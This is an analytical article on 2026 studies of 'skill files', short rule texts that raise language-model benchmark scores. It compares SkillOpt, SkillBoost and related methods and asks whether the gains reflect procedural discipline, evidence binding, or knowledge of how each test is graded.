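# Why capable language models skip careful procedure unless told to: answer format, evidence binding and what the gap means for evaluation

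## What does it mean for a capable model to lack procedural discipline?

Large language models can read a scanned page, search an archive or edit a spreadsheet, but on tests of this kind of work they lose marks through errors that look careless. The answer has the wrong units, comes from the neighbouring column, or is in a form that the grading program cannot parse. The models seem to lack procedural discipline, which means carrying out the careful steps a task needs (find the right field, check it, answer in the required form) without being told to. In 2026 two research groups reported that a short file of written rules prevents many such errors without any change to the model, and both described what the rules supply as discipline.

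*SkillBoost* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on document images in which a model is asked for the low estimate for loaned space. The model finds the right row, reads the range printed there as "$ 585 - 770", and answers 585. The grader marks this wrong because the answer lacks the currency sign. Since the model had already read the sign, Lin and colleagues place the fault in the final step, where the model extracts its answer. They add a rule telling the model to copy the smaller number together with its printed currency sign when a question asks for the low estimate.

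The test would have deducted the same mark if the model had taken its figure from the wrong row. That error would give anyone budgeting with the answer a wrong number, whereas 585 is the right number, and they would probably supply the missing dollar sign without noticing.

Evidence binding means tying an answer to the exact field, row, column, cell or passage that the question asks about. Answer formatting means giving the answer in the form the reader or grader requires, including units, rounding, length, spacing and tags. The 585 answer has good binding and bad formatting. Lin and colleagues also show a binding error, in which a model asked what a table studies copied numerical ranges from the cells when the answer was in the title, PLASMA ALBUMIN LEVELS. In another of their cases, the model found the correct flight number but left out the aircraft type, "(DC 10)", printed next to it.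 Whether that is a careless omission or just a short answer depends on what the asker wanted.

### What a wrong mark can mean

A wrong mark can have at least four causes: missing knowledge, a misreading, a skipped step, or a convention that nobody stated.

If a model does not know the theorem behind a mathematics question, telling it to check its work will not produce the answer. Lin and colleagues roughly separate this kind of failure from lapses in procedure by changing the rules the model is given. They call failures that persist however often the rules change "capability gaps", and failures that go away after an edit "strategy defects". But a rule can fix a failure by supplying a missing fact as well as by enforcing a neglected habit, and this test counts both as fixing a strategy defect.

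*Seeing is not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines the difference between misreading an image and skipping a step. Let e(I) be the evidence that a model extracts from an image I, and let P be the process that leads from that evidence, the question Q and the decision d to the correct answer. A perceptual failure occurs when e(I) lacks the evidence needed for the decision. A process failure occurs when e(I) contains that evidence but the model's answer still differs from P(e(I), Q, d). The paper's example is a photograph of several cars in different colours, with the question "What color is the car?" A model that lists every car and its colour, then answers with a single colour, has extracted the evidence it needed but skipped checking whether the question picks out one car.

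*Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses a slightly different classification. It sorts wrong answers about images into misperception, correct perception that the model's language habits then override, and correct perception followed by faulty logic. Dai and colleagues would call the last two process failures. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed the labels and the researchers reviewed them by hand, so the sorting involves some judgement.

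A model may also fail a test because it does not follow an unstated convention, even if it has read the task and reasoned correctly. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 0 out of 200 on a test where spot-checks found it reasoning its way to correct answers. For 167 of the tasks, the grading program looked for a closing line that began with the word ANSWER, which the model did not reliably write. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that the model could not do the tasks. In *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, Chen, Chen and Kong (2026) describe a similar problem when a model asks a piece of software to run by naming a function and its inputs. If the right call is math.gcd(a, b), a model may choose that function and those inputs but score zero because it labels them "function_name" and "parameters" when the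 strict scorer accepts only "name" and "arguments".

In the 585 answer, the model extracted the dollar sign and then dropped it. By the definition of Dai and colleagues, that is a process failure if P includes the step "copy the printed currency sign", and not a failure otherwise. The test's builders decide whether P includes that step, since the image alone can't determine it. For DocVQA, the document benchmark that Lin and colleagues use, Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar (2020) told their annotators to enter each answer verbatim from the page.

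Exact-match scoring marks an answer right only if it equals the stored answer, usually after light clean-up. Mathew and colleagues preferred average normalized Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), which gives partial credit based on how many characters would have to change. *DocIntent* (2026) describes an answer's score as 1 minus its normalized edit distance, or zero if that distance reaches 0.5. If the stored answer is "$585", then "585" is one edit away over four characters and scores 0.75, but "$595" also scores 0.75. Because ANLS penalizes the missing sign and the wrong digit equally, an evaluator can't tell from the score which kind of error the model made.

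Chen and colleagues use two checks that better separate answer format from procedure. Canonicalized rescoring scores the same outputs again after removing differences in form that don't affect meaning. In their version, equivalent labels such as "function_name" and "name" are treated as the same, but a wrong function or a missing input still counts as an error. A format-only control uses a prompt that states the required output form but gives no procedure for solving the task. If that prompt raises the score as much as a full set of rules does, the gain from the rules is not evidence that the model picked up a procedure.

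### Where the claim comes from

*SKILLOPT* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, May 2026) makes the claim. Its method, SkillOpt, trains a skill file, a short text of procedures and rules placed in the model's context before it starts a task. The idea of skill files predates this paper and extends beyond it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a reusable procedural artifact. It uses the term "procedural gap" for the problem skills address, which is that a model can have access to a tool but still lack a procedure for when to use it, how to combine it with other tools and how to check the results.

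SkillOpt edits a skill file in a loop. The model under test attempts a batch of tasks with the current file. A second model, the optimizer, reads the scored attempts and proposes a few additions, deletions or replacements in the text. The tested model then attempts a separate set of tasks with the edited file, and the loop keeps the edits only if the score on that set strictly improves. The tested model's weights don't change, and neither does the harness, which is the software that runs the model on a task and gives it tools, files and turns. The finished files are short, between 379 and 1,995 tokens in the six runs that Yang and colleagues describe in detail, and each took between one and four accepted edits.

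Skill files, harnesses and checking steps are all scaffolding, which is anything people add around an unchanged model to help it perform. Writing a skill file is also a form of what evaluators call elicitation, which is prompting, tooling or training used to try to get the best performance a model can give. The natural comparison is a zero-shot test, in which the model gets the task and the benchmark's default prompt, without worked examples or an added procedure.

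The gains over that baseline were large, averaging 23.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5 in plain chat. Yang and colleagues then looked at the rules in the finished files and wrote that several encode forms of discipline that frontier models, meaning those of the first half of 2026, "do not apply zero-shot". Elsewhere in the paper they make the stronger claim that the rules "consistently encode the discipline that frontier models lack zero-shot".

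Lin and colleagues followed in July 2026 with SkillBoost, a related method that tries several candidate repairs at once and rejects any that breaks too many tasks the model already solved. They summarize the rules the method learned as "discipline over knowledge". They describe these rules as "systematic application protocols that the model already possesses" but does not use reliably unless told.

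This goes further than Yang and colleagues do. Lin and colleagues infer that the model already has the rules from how the rules read and from the fact that they raise scores. That is a claim about what is inside the model, whereas its failure to apply a rule can be observed in its behaviour. For small models, Yang and colleagues instead suggest that a skill file can supply procedural knowledge that the weights do not yet hold. They consider prompt length, optimizer strength and the peculiarities of one skill format as rival explanations for their gains, but they do not discuss whether the rules mostly told the model what the grader wanted.

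### The rules and the tests behind them

Yang and colleagues name three kinds of discipline: answer formatting, evidence binding and search bookkeeping (keeping track of where one has already looked). Lin and colleagues add function-call syntax. In the table below, the OfficeQA rule covers answer formatting, the DocVQA rule covers evidence binding, the ALFWorld rule covers search bookkeeping and the BFCL rule covers function-call syntax. The BFCL wording comes from Lin and colleagues, and the rest comes from Yang and colleagues.

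| Benchmark | What the model has to do | From a learned rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DocVQA | Answer questions about images of letters, forms, tables and reports | "bind the question to the exact visual row/header/field" |
| OfficeQA | Find and compute figures from decades of U.S. Treasury Bulletins | "output exactly the requested rounded value without extra labels" |
| SpreadsheetBench | Change Excel workbooks by writing code | "write evaluated static values across the full requested target range" |
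| SearchQA | Answer short clues from text that a search engine returned | "choose the shortest canonical entity" |
| LiveMathematicianBench | Pick the one option, out of several, that fits a theorem | "rank choices by theorem strength" |
| ALFWorld | Find, clean, heat or move objects in a simulated household | "Keep a horizon-aware visited/frontier ledger" |
| BFCL (Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard) | Call the right software functions with the right inputs | "use EXACT function names with zero substitutions" |

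Microsoft's *SkillOpt* announcement compares such rules to "a seasoned practitioner's advice", and some of them do read that way. For example, a clerk looking up a figure checks the row label and column heading, and someone looking for a mug does not open the same drawer twice. Databricks' *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) reports that the OfficeQA archive has 89,000 pages, with changing units, long footnotes and figures that later issues revise, so keeping track of the table, date and unit is part of the task.

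Other rules, such as the one for SpreadsheetBench, only make sense to someone who knows the test. The models edit workbooks with openpyxl, a Python library that does not calculate formulas. If a model writes =SUM(A2:C2) into a cell, Excel will show the right total when a person opens the file, but the grader reads only stored values and the cell has none. A live formula is often better practice in an office, but it is marked wrong on this benchmark. Few careful readers would guess the rule in SkillBoost's DocVQA skill that initials must have no space between them, so that "R.W. Engel" is right and "R. W. Engel" is wrong.

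Lin and colleagues note that in their ALFWorld runs the agent sees only the two most recent steps of its own history. The bookkeeping rule of sweeping the rooms systematically is sensible, but it makes up for memory that the set-up does not provide.

The BFCL rules fit the word "discipline" least well. They forbid exploratory calls such as listing a folder or looking up past bookings, though many people would consider it careful to look first. The second version of the skill requires the model to log in to the messaging service before sending a message, but the fourth forbids that login call. The harness executes a call only if it is inside one particular pair of tags. The fourth version lists this as its most important rule, and no model could work it out just by being careful.

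The two groups' rules for LiveMathematicianBench differ. Under Yang and colleagues' rule, the model should choose a stronger statement over a true but weaker one if it can justify the stronger one. Lin and colleagues, working with Qwen-3.7-max, attributed 11 errors to a preference for the strongest statement. They replaced that preference with a check that rejects any option that needs assumptions the problem does not give or omits a conclusion the assumptions support. The rules are compatible on a generous reading, but a model that applied the first carelessly would make the mistakes the second is meant to prevent.

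The skill files mix good habits with inside information, which is unsurprising given how they are made. In SkillBoost, the model that diagnoses failures works from the stored correct answers, and in SkillOpt, the optimizer reads scores and the grader's feedback. The tested model has none of this in the no-skill condition. If its score rises after it receives the rules, they could have brought out a habit it lacks when left alone or given it information it never had. A low score without the rules is a warning about how the model will behave at work if the difference is mostly habit, but largely reflects how the test is set up if the difference is mostly information.

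## How much do scores rise when the procedure is written down?

GPT-5.5 with only the default prompts averages 58.8 percent across the six benchmarks that Yang and colleagues use. With skill files from SkillOpt, it averages 82.3 percent. Short files written by human experts bring it to about 73.7 percent, so a little under two-thirds of the gain needs no training loop. That share varies widely by benchmark, from nearly the whole gain on DocVQA to almost none of it on LiveMathematicianBench.

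### How SkillOpt trains a file

SkillOpt splits each benchmark into training, selection and test items, by default in the ratio 2:1:7. The training items supply mistakes to learn from, the selection items decide which version of the file to keep, and the test items give the final score. Yang and colleagues write the choice of the best skill, s*, as follows (with the notation slightly simplified):

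s* = arg max over s in C(D_train) of (1/|D_sel|) × Σ r(x, s), summed over every x in D_sel

C(D_train) is the set of candidate files that the loop produces from the training items. D_sel is the selection set, and r(x, s) is the model's score, from 0 to 1, on item x with file s in its context. The chosen file is the candidate with the highest average score on the selection items. The reported result is that file's average score on the test items.

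In practice the loop never has all the candidates side by side. It improves one file step by step:

1. The tested model attempts 40 training tasks with the current file. The harness records its messages, tool calls, answers and scores.
2. The optimizer model reads the failures and the successes separately, in groups of eight. It proposes corrective rules for errors that recur within a group, and rules that protect what already works.
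3. The optimizer merges the proposals, gives priority to those that fix failures, and ranks them. The loop applies the top four at most, and the limit falls to two as training goes on.
4. The edited file replaces the old one only if it strictly raises the score on the selection tasks. Otherwise the loop discards the edits but shows them to the optimizer later in the same pass, so that it does not propose them again.

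The loop makes four passes over the training items. In the runs on GPT-5.5, the optimizer was also GPT-5.5, so no stronger model supplied the knowledge. GPT-5.5 could evidently write the rules itself once it was shown scored attempts.

From the second pass on, the optimizer also compares the model's results on 20 training tasks under the previous and current files, then writes a block of general guidance into a protected part of the file. When Yang and colleagues removed both this block and the optimizer's own notes, the SpreadsheetBench score fell from 77.5 to 55.0. According to the paper, the block has to pass the selection test like any other edit, but Microsoft's *SkillOpt Documentation & Reproduction Guide* says the code inserts it by default whether or not it helps. Anyone rerunning the method should check this setting. The discrepancy doesn't invalidate the test scores, because the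 test items stay out of the optimization loop in both cases.

The selection test can be weak. LiveMathematicianBench has 35 training questions, so the default ratio leaves about 18 for selection, and one extra correct answer is enough to get an edit accepted.

### What GPT-5.5 gained

The table gives GPT-5.5's test scores in plain chat, in percent. For the "one-shot" column, GPT-5.5 wrote a skill file from a general description of the task and never revised it. The last column is the hand-written file's gain over no skill divided by SkillOpt's gain over no skill.

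| Benchmark | No skill | One-shot | Hand-written | SkillOpt | Hand-written share of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SearchQA | 77.7 | 80.9 | 81.8 | 87.3 | 43% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 41.8 | 43.2 | 72.9 | 80.7 | 80% |
| OfficeQA | 33.1 | 51.7 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 87% |
| DocVQA | 78.8 | 89.6 | 90.1 | 91.2 | 91% |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 37.6 | 40.0 | 38.4 | 66.9 | 3% |
| ALFWorld | 83.6 | 93.3 | 91.8 | 95.5 | 69% |

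Three of the SkillOpt scores are slightly higher than those from the default settings. The SearchQA and SpreadsheetBench scores match the best results in the paper's tuning experiments, and the LiveMathematicianBench score matches the best of five runs that varied the limit on edits. The default settings gave 87.1, 77.5 and 61.3 respectively. Using those scores would lower the average gain from 23.5 points to 22.0.

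LiveMathematicianBench is also noisy. Its score ranged from 53.2 to 70.5 depending on the settings and the amount of training data, and two entries for what should be the same default configuration are 61.3 and 56.5. Even the lowest of these scores is well above 37.6, so the effect is clearly positive, but the exact figure of 29.3 points is unreliable.

Yang and colleagues stress that this took few edits. The loop accepted four on SearchQA and SpreadsheetBench, three on DocVQA, two on ALFWorld, and one each on OfficeQA and LiveMathematicianBench. They credit the entire 39.0-point gain on OfficeQA to its one accepted edit.

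The count is of accepted updates, and one update can include up to four changes to the text. The OfficeQA file grew from 145 tokens to 883. The loop also began with starting files of between 16 and 516 tokens, and anything they contributed counts toward the gain over no skill.

The starting files may have contributed a lot, judging by the paper's token counts. The OfficeQA run used 20.8 million tokens, at a stated 1.1 million per point gained. That implies a gain of about 19 points, but the headline gain is 39. The same calculation gives about 6 points on LiveMathematicianBench, where the headline gain is 29, although the figures do agree on SpreadsheetBench. Yang and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. If the tokens per point were calculated from the gain over the starting file, then that file accounted for about half the headline gain on OfficeQA and most of it on LiveMathematicianBench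 before the loop made any edits.

### What a hand-written file already achieves

With GPT-5.5, the hand-written file raises the DocVQA score by 11.3 points, compared with 12.4 for SkillOpt. The gains are 33.8 and 39.0 points on OfficeQA, and 31.1 and 38.9 on SpreadsheetBench. With GPT-5.4, the hand-written file achieves 80, 73 and 85 percent of SkillOpt's gain on the same three benchmarks. These look like tasks where the model could already do most of the work and mainly needed to be told the rules. SkillOpt's training run on DocVQA used 188.2 million tokens, and the resulting file scored 1.1 points higher than the one an expert wrote by hand.

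The one-shot files help to show whether stating the rules works by giving the model new information or by prompting it to use what it already knows. On DocVQA, GPT-5.5's own one-shot file raises the score by 10.8 points. The model could therefore write down nearly all the rules it needed from a description of the task, yet it didn't follow them under the default prompt. This fits fairly well with the idea that the model neglects a procedure it already knows, though the description may have mentioned how the benchmark scores answers.

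The one-shot file raises the SpreadsheetBench score by 1.4 points, while the expert's file raises it by 31.1. The expert apparently knew something that GPT-5.5 did not infer. An obvious candidate is that the grader cannot read live formulas. If so, much of the expert file's gain comes from information about the test.

LiveMathematicianBench is the exception, with only 0.8 of the 29.3 points coming from the hand-written file. This low share shows that the expert did not write down whatever helped, but not that the training loop discovered real mathematical procedure. SkillOpt's rule of preferring the strongest justified statement is partly a convention about which of several true options is marked correct, and an expert could easily have missed it.

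Another of the paper's experiments fits this reading. With a single training example, SkillOpt reached 59.1 on LiveMathematicianBench but only 47.5 on SpreadsheetBench, where it needed a fifth of the training items to reach 69.0. One scored LiveMathematicianBench question can reveal that the correct answer is the strongest true option, but it can't teach much mathematics. The starting file may also have contributed to the 59.1. The value of the hand-written file on this benchmark also depends on the model. It accounts for 4.8 of the 7.2 points with GPT-5.4, but it lowers the scores of GPT-5.4-nano and two Qwen models.

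### SkillBoost and its results

Lin and colleagues designed SkillBoost to keep a skill file from overfitting to a few failures. An analyzer model works backward through each failed attempt to find the earliest wrong step, then groups failures that a single edit could plausibly fix. SkillBoost then generates four candidate repairs, which differ in which group of failures they address first and in whether they change only the faulty rule or related rules too. It tests all four on the tasks the model failed, then tests the best two on the full set.

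For a candidate file s', let Fix(s') be the share of all tasks that the model newly gets right, and Regress(s') the share that it newly gets wrong. SkillBoost accepts the candidate only if

Fix(s') − Regress(s') > 0 and Regress(s') < ε,

where ε caps the damage that an edit may do to tasks the model already solved. In one SpreadsheetBench run with Kimi K2.6, a repair expanded a rule from 87 lines to 150. It fixed 20 tasks and broke 23, so the method rejected it.

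SkillOpt keeps its selection items apart from its training items. SkillBoost accepts or rejects edits on the same set of tasks that the failures came from, so only its test score is an independent check. Those test scores, without a skill and with SkillBoost's, were:

| Model | SpreadsheetBench | BFCL | LiveMathematicianBench | ALFWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.0 → 82.5 | 32.7 → 54.0 | 28.6 → 76.0 | 80.6 → 92.9 |
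| Qwen-3.7-max | 54.6 → 77.9 | 49.3 → 52.6 | 19.2 → 36.0 | 71.2 → 82.0 |
| Qwen-3.6-plus | 52.5 → 75.0 | 50.7 → 53.0 | 17.6 → 34.4 | 60.6 → 87.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49.6 → 80.0 | 27.3 → 44.6 | 28.0 → 46.4 | 55.2 → 64.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45.0 → 62.5 | 27.0 → 34.7 | 40.0 → 50.4 | 63.5 → 70.1 |

Scores rise by 17.7 points on average, close to the 17.6 that Yang and colleagues report across their seven models in plain chat. The average gain is again large on SpreadsheetBench, at 25.2 points. On BFCL it is 10.4 points, and the two Qwen models' scores barely change.

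SkillBoost's largest gain is 47.4 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 on LiveMathematicianBench, but Lin and colleagues ran every model with its thinking mode switched off. The benchmark's questions have five options, so the two Qwen models scored at about chance without a skill.

An early version of the skill instructed Qwen-3.7-max to put only the option letter inside the answer tag, with no explanation. The model then answered nine training questions with a bare letter and no reasoning. The revised skill instructed it to examine every option before answering. The experimenters had turned thinking mode off, and this rule restores some of the lost reasoning, so part of the LiveMathematicianBench gain probably comes just from thinking before answering. That is procedure in a sense, but a user who leaves thinking mode on may already have it.

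The gains on DocVQA were much smaller. Qwen-3.6-plus rose from 86.0 to 92.0, Qwen-3.7-plus from 86.7 to 90.7, and Kimi K2.6 from 86.7 to 91.3. Each score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 150. If the test set had 150 questions, the gains of 4.0 to 6.0 points represent six to nine more correct answers. On EMMA, a benchmark of reasoning about images, the same three models gained between 18.1 and 22.7 points.

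Hand-written files did less well here than in the SkillOpt experiments. On SpreadsheetBench, they produced about 47 percent of SkillBoost's gain, averaged over the five models, and one-shot files produced about 67 percent. This reverses the order Yang and colleagues found with GPT-5.5 and weakens the argument that a model can't guess the spreadsheet rules for itself. The result may depend on how much the task description revealed. A hand-written file's share also depends on who wrote it, so the 80 or 90 percent in the SkillOpt results is an estimate from one set of files.

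Scores also fell when Lin and colleagues removed the headings and hierarchy from the finished skill files for Qwen-3.7-max but kept the content. The LiveMathematicianBench score dropped from 36.0 to 28.8, losing 7.2 of the 16.8 points the skill had added. Scores on the other three benchmarks fell by between 0.6 and 2.5 points. Either headings help this model a great deal on mathematics questions, or the benchmark is noisy enough for scores to move by seven points by chance.

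### What the models were told without a skill

All of these gains are measured from the no-skill score, so the default prompts matter as much as the skill files. Yang and colleagues say the no-skill model ran with "the benchmark's default system prompt", and Lin and colleagues describe their baseline in nearly the same words. Neither paper prints the prompts, so readers can't tell whether the no-skill model had been told to copy DocVQA answers exactly as printed, to round OfficeQA figures in a particular way, or to write values instead of formulas.

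On DocVQA with no skill, GPT-5.5 scores 78.8 in plain chat, below the 86.9 of Qwen3.5-4B, which has only four billion parameters. The small model is unlikely to be better at reading documents. With skill files, GPT-5.5 rises to 91.2 and the small model to 89.0. GPT-5.5 also scores 87.2 with no skill when it runs inside the coding agent Codex. Its low score in plain chat therefore seems to come from a mismatch between the default prompt and the way it tends to answer, and much of its 12.4-point gain seems to come from removing that mismatch.

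OfficeQA has a similar oddity. Without a skill, GPT-5.5 scores 33.1, well below the older GPT-5.4 at 50.0. With SkillOpt's files, GPT-5.5 leads by 72.1 to 62.8. The learned rule for this benchmark begins with the instruction to "treat oracle parsed pages as primary evidence". Oracle pages are normally pages that the experimenters already know contain the answer. If the default prompt did not explain what these pages were, GPT-5.5 may have used its allowance of up to 24 tool calls to look elsewhere. That would be a sensible response to an unexplained file, so the low score would be weak evidence that the model lacks discipline.

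The ALFWorld results are the best evidence that the files can change a model's behavior as well as the form of its answers. A run succeeds when the right object ends up in the right place and condition, so tidier answers can't account for much of the gain. Lin and colleagues report that their skill cut the average number of steps by 35.3 percent, mostly because the model stopped searching places it had already checked. Their set-up gave the model a short memory, which made such repetition more likely.

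Neither paper has a format-only control, which would make the experiment cleaner. The hand-written files are a poor substitute because an expert would naturally mix advice about format with advice about procedure.

### Whether the rules carry over

A skill file that contains general good practice should help other models in other settings. Both groups tested this by using finished files with models or harnesses other than the ones they were trained on. In the table below, "transferred" scores come from these files, and "trained in place" scores come from files trained on the model or harness that uses them. Codex and Claude Code are coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both ran GPT-5.5. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro rows come from Lin and colleagues, with the no-skill scores taken from their main results. The other rows come from Yang and colleagues.

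| File trained on | Used on | Benchmark | No skill | Transferred | Trained in place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | SpreadsheetBench | 36.1 | 45.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-nano | SpreadsheetBench | 23.5 | 26.5 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | LiveMathematicianBench | 14.7 | 19.2 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-nano | LiveMathematicianBench | 23.2 | 28.8 | 27.2 |
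| Codex | Claude Code | SpreadsheetBench | 22.1 | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| Claude Code | Codex | SpreadsheetBench | 27.5 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| Codex | Claude Code | LiveMathematicianBench | 40.8 | 42.4 | 56.5 |
| Claude Code | Codex | LiveMathematicianBench | 35.2 | 48.0 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SpreadsheetBench | 49.6 | 71.1 | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | BFCL | 27.3 | 35.0 | 44.6 |
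| Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | LiveMathematicianBench | 28.0 | 31.2 | 46.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ALFWorld | 55.2 | 55.5 | 64.3 |

Every transferred file raised scores compared with no skill, but the gains varied widely. The spreadsheet file moved from Codex to Claude Code raised the score by 59.7 points. (The project page of Yang and colleagues gives 31.8 for the same transfer, without explanation.) Claude's ALFWorld file raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by only 0.3 points, though DeepSeek's own file raised it by 9.1. Lin and colleagues compare transferred files only with hand-written ones. That makes DeepSeek's 0.3-point gain look slightly larger, because the hand-written ALFWorld file had lowered the model's score a little.

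The spreadsheet skill's transfer between Codex and Claude Code is good evidence that the file isn't a list of Codex commands, because the two harnesses offer different tools. In Microsoft's announcement, Yang and colleagues suggest that transfer shows the skills to be "reusable workflow knowledge rather than benchmark-specific instructions", but the spreadsheet result can't show that because the benchmark and the grader stayed the same. For example, an instruction to write static values because the grader doesn't calculate formulas would transfer perfectly between harnesses but still be specific to the benchmark.

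Testing whether a skill file teaches general procedure requires a different benchmark from the one it was trained on. Yang and colleagues ran one such test, moving a file trained on OlympiadBench to Omni-MATH, another collection of competition mathematics. Compared with using no skill file, scores rose by 3.7 points for GPT-5.4, 1.8 for GPT-5.4-mini and 1.3 for GPT-5.4-nano. Lin and colleagues moved Claude's LiveMathematicianBench file to OlympiadBench, where it beat a hand-written file by 6.0 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 14.0 with Kimi K2.6. They give no score without a skill file, and thinking mode was off again.

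So some of the advice is general, at least in mathematics, but it raises scores by only a few points, compared with tens of points for the headline gains. Neither group tested a DocVQA file on another set of documents or a SpreadsheetBench file on another set of workbooks. Talk of discipline sounds most natural for those tasks, and a good result there would be the most convincing.

On EB-ALFRED, a simulated household benchmark with images, Lin and colleagues also compared skill files with fine-tuning. Qwen3.7-Plus produced both the skill files and the fine-tuning examples for three smaller models. Qwen3-VL-4B's score rose from 18.7 to 27.3 with the skill file and to 32.7 with fine-tuning. Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 22.7 to 39.0 with the skill file and to 34.7 with fine-tuning. A page of text can thus help about as much as a modest training run, which suggests that these models were not missing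 much information.

### Later runs and newer models

The SkillBoost paper comes closest to an independent replication of SkillOpt, which Lin and colleagues ran as a rival method on their five models. Compared with using no skill, SkillOpt raised scores by 11.1 to 20.4 points on SpreadsheetBench, 8.8 to 21.0 on LiveMathematicianBench and 4.2 to 11.5 on ALFWorld, but it lowered the BFCL scores of both Qwen models. The basic finding therefore holds when the laboratory and model family change.

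On SpreadsheetBench, the expert's hand-written file beat SkillOpt with Claude Opus 4.6 (72.5 to 70.4) and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro (70.4 to 69.6), so the claim that SkillOpt always beats an expert's file is false. Researchers rarely tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own, so these small differences shouldn't count for much.

In *SkillSpec*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four OpenAI models on the same six benchmarks, the oldest being GPT-4.1 and the newest GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers work at Microsoft, as do several of SkillOpt's developers, so this is more a follow-up than an outside check. They object that a SkillOpt edit can pass the selection test once and then fail to repeat the gain. SkillSpec therefore runs the comparison several times. It accepts an edit only if the total gain is large enough and, with the threshold they describe, the edit doesn't break more tasks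 than it fixes in any single run. It also reorganizes the finished file to suit the task, for example as a set of linked steps.

SkillSpec scored an average of 6.53 points above SkillOpt across the four models. The margin was 12.26 points with GPT-4.1 and 4.14 with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the choice of skill file still affected the score with the newest model tested.

*Skill Issues* (Schneider, Ghilardi and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea outside these benchmarks, on tasks that involve writing to a data lakehouse, a large store of business data. Programs check the state of the store afterward. In a preliminary test on hundreds of tasks, optimized skills improved the reward on held-out tasks by 31.9 percent. Because the score depends on what the agent did to the data, the gain is less likely to come from better answer formatting, although optimization can still fit a skill to what the programs check.

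None of these comparisons includes a frontier model released since September 2026. The gains of 20 points or more were in those released in the first half of that year, and it is still unknown how much a skill file adds to current models.

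## How often do models take the answer from the wrong field, row or cell?

A skill file with a rule about evidence binding raised GPT-5.5's DocVQA score by 12.4 points. DocVQA scores only the answer, so the gain doesn't show how often the model had been using the wrong field.

Studies that directly look for binding errors report very different rates. *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a study of optimization problems written in prose, attributes 60 to 92 percent of failures to binding errors. *MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can learn from manuals, diagrams and videos, attributes only about 5 to 11 percent of failures to looking in the wrong place. The two studies use different tasks and define binding errors differently.

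### The steps of evidence binding

Taking a figure from a table involves at least six steps. The model has to work out what the question asks for, find the matching label or header, follow the row and column to the cell, identify the date and unit that apply, copy the whole value, and check that no other cell qualifies. The invented table below gives a company's operating results by depot, in thousands of dollars, with losses in parentheses.

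| Depot | 2022 | 2023 forecast | 2023 actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northport | 38 | 52 | (45) |
| Northport Marina | 12 | 14 | 17 |
| Southport | 61 | 60 | 64 |
| Northport, after audit | 36 | – | (49) |

Suppose someone asks for Northport's final result for 2023. The right answer is a loss of $49,000, from the bottom row. A slip at any step gives a different answer:

| Step | Slip | Answer |
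| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify what is asked | Gives the expected result instead of the final one | Profit of $52,000 |
| Find the label | Takes Northport Marina for Northport | Profit of $17,000 |
| Follow the row and column | Lands one row too high | Profit of $64,000 |
| Take the date and unit | Misses "thousands" | Loss of $49 |
| Copy the whole value | Drops the parentheses | Profit of $49,000 |
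| Check for other cells | Stops at the first Northport row | Loss of $45,000 |

A loss of $49 might make a reader suspicious, but the other five answers would go unnoticed in most reports. The errors also need different fixes. A sharper image may help a model that takes a value from the wrong row, while a model that stops at the first Northport row has read everything correctly and needs to check the remaining rows.

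With partial credit, an answer from the wrong cell can score higher than one from the right cell. If the correct answer is "(49)", then under ANLS "(45)" from the wrong row would score 0.75, while "49" from the right cell would score zero because it lacks the parentheses.

### Looking in the wrong place or misreading the right one

*CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that made one binding error and then did the rest correctly. The task was to find a parking board headed "Zone Leidseplein" in a photograph, add its number to 2011, and give China's first-quarter GDP growth for the resulting year. The board reads "Max. 14 dagen" (at most 14 days), so the year is 2025 and the answer is 5.4 percent. The model, which the paper does not name, took 102 from a white sign nearby. It added 102 to 2011 to get 2113 and returned no answer for that year.

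This mistake was easy to notice because there is no GDP data for 2113. If the other sign had read 12, the model could have returned the growth figure for 2023, and nothing would have looked wrong.

Wei and colleagues tested six models on CLBench-V, which has 3,443 items drawn from subway maps, charts, scientific papers, financial reports and other material. The best model, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B, scored 28.5 percent overall, and GPT-5.4 scored 18.9 percent. The researchers sort failures into six types, including "evidence misbinding", in which a model attaches evidence to the wrong entity, figure, page or option. They don't count the failures of each type, so their results don't show how common misbinding is.

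A count of binding errors based on Wei and colleagues' labels would probably be too low. In another of their cases, a model found the right opinion-poll chart but mixed up the group of respondents and the response category, and gave 33 percent instead of 18. They call this "context misuse" because the model had reached the relevant chart. Under the six steps above, it is a binding error, because the model took the value from the wrong place in the chart.

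The benchmark's financial reports give indirect evidence that binding is hard even when the prompt lists the procedure. The model has to compute return on equity (ROE) by a standard formula:

ROE = (net profit / revenue) × (revenue / total assets) × (total assets / equity)

Revenue and total assets cancel out, so the answer depends on just two figures, net profit and equity. The prompt specifies which quantities to extract and which ratios to compute. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored only 12.6 percent. The arithmetic is simple and all but one of the 206 reports are longer than 64,000 tokens, so the main difficulty is probably finding the right two figures. However, the scoring requires an exact match, and companies can report more than one defensible figure for equity, so some of the failures may be disagreements about which one to use.

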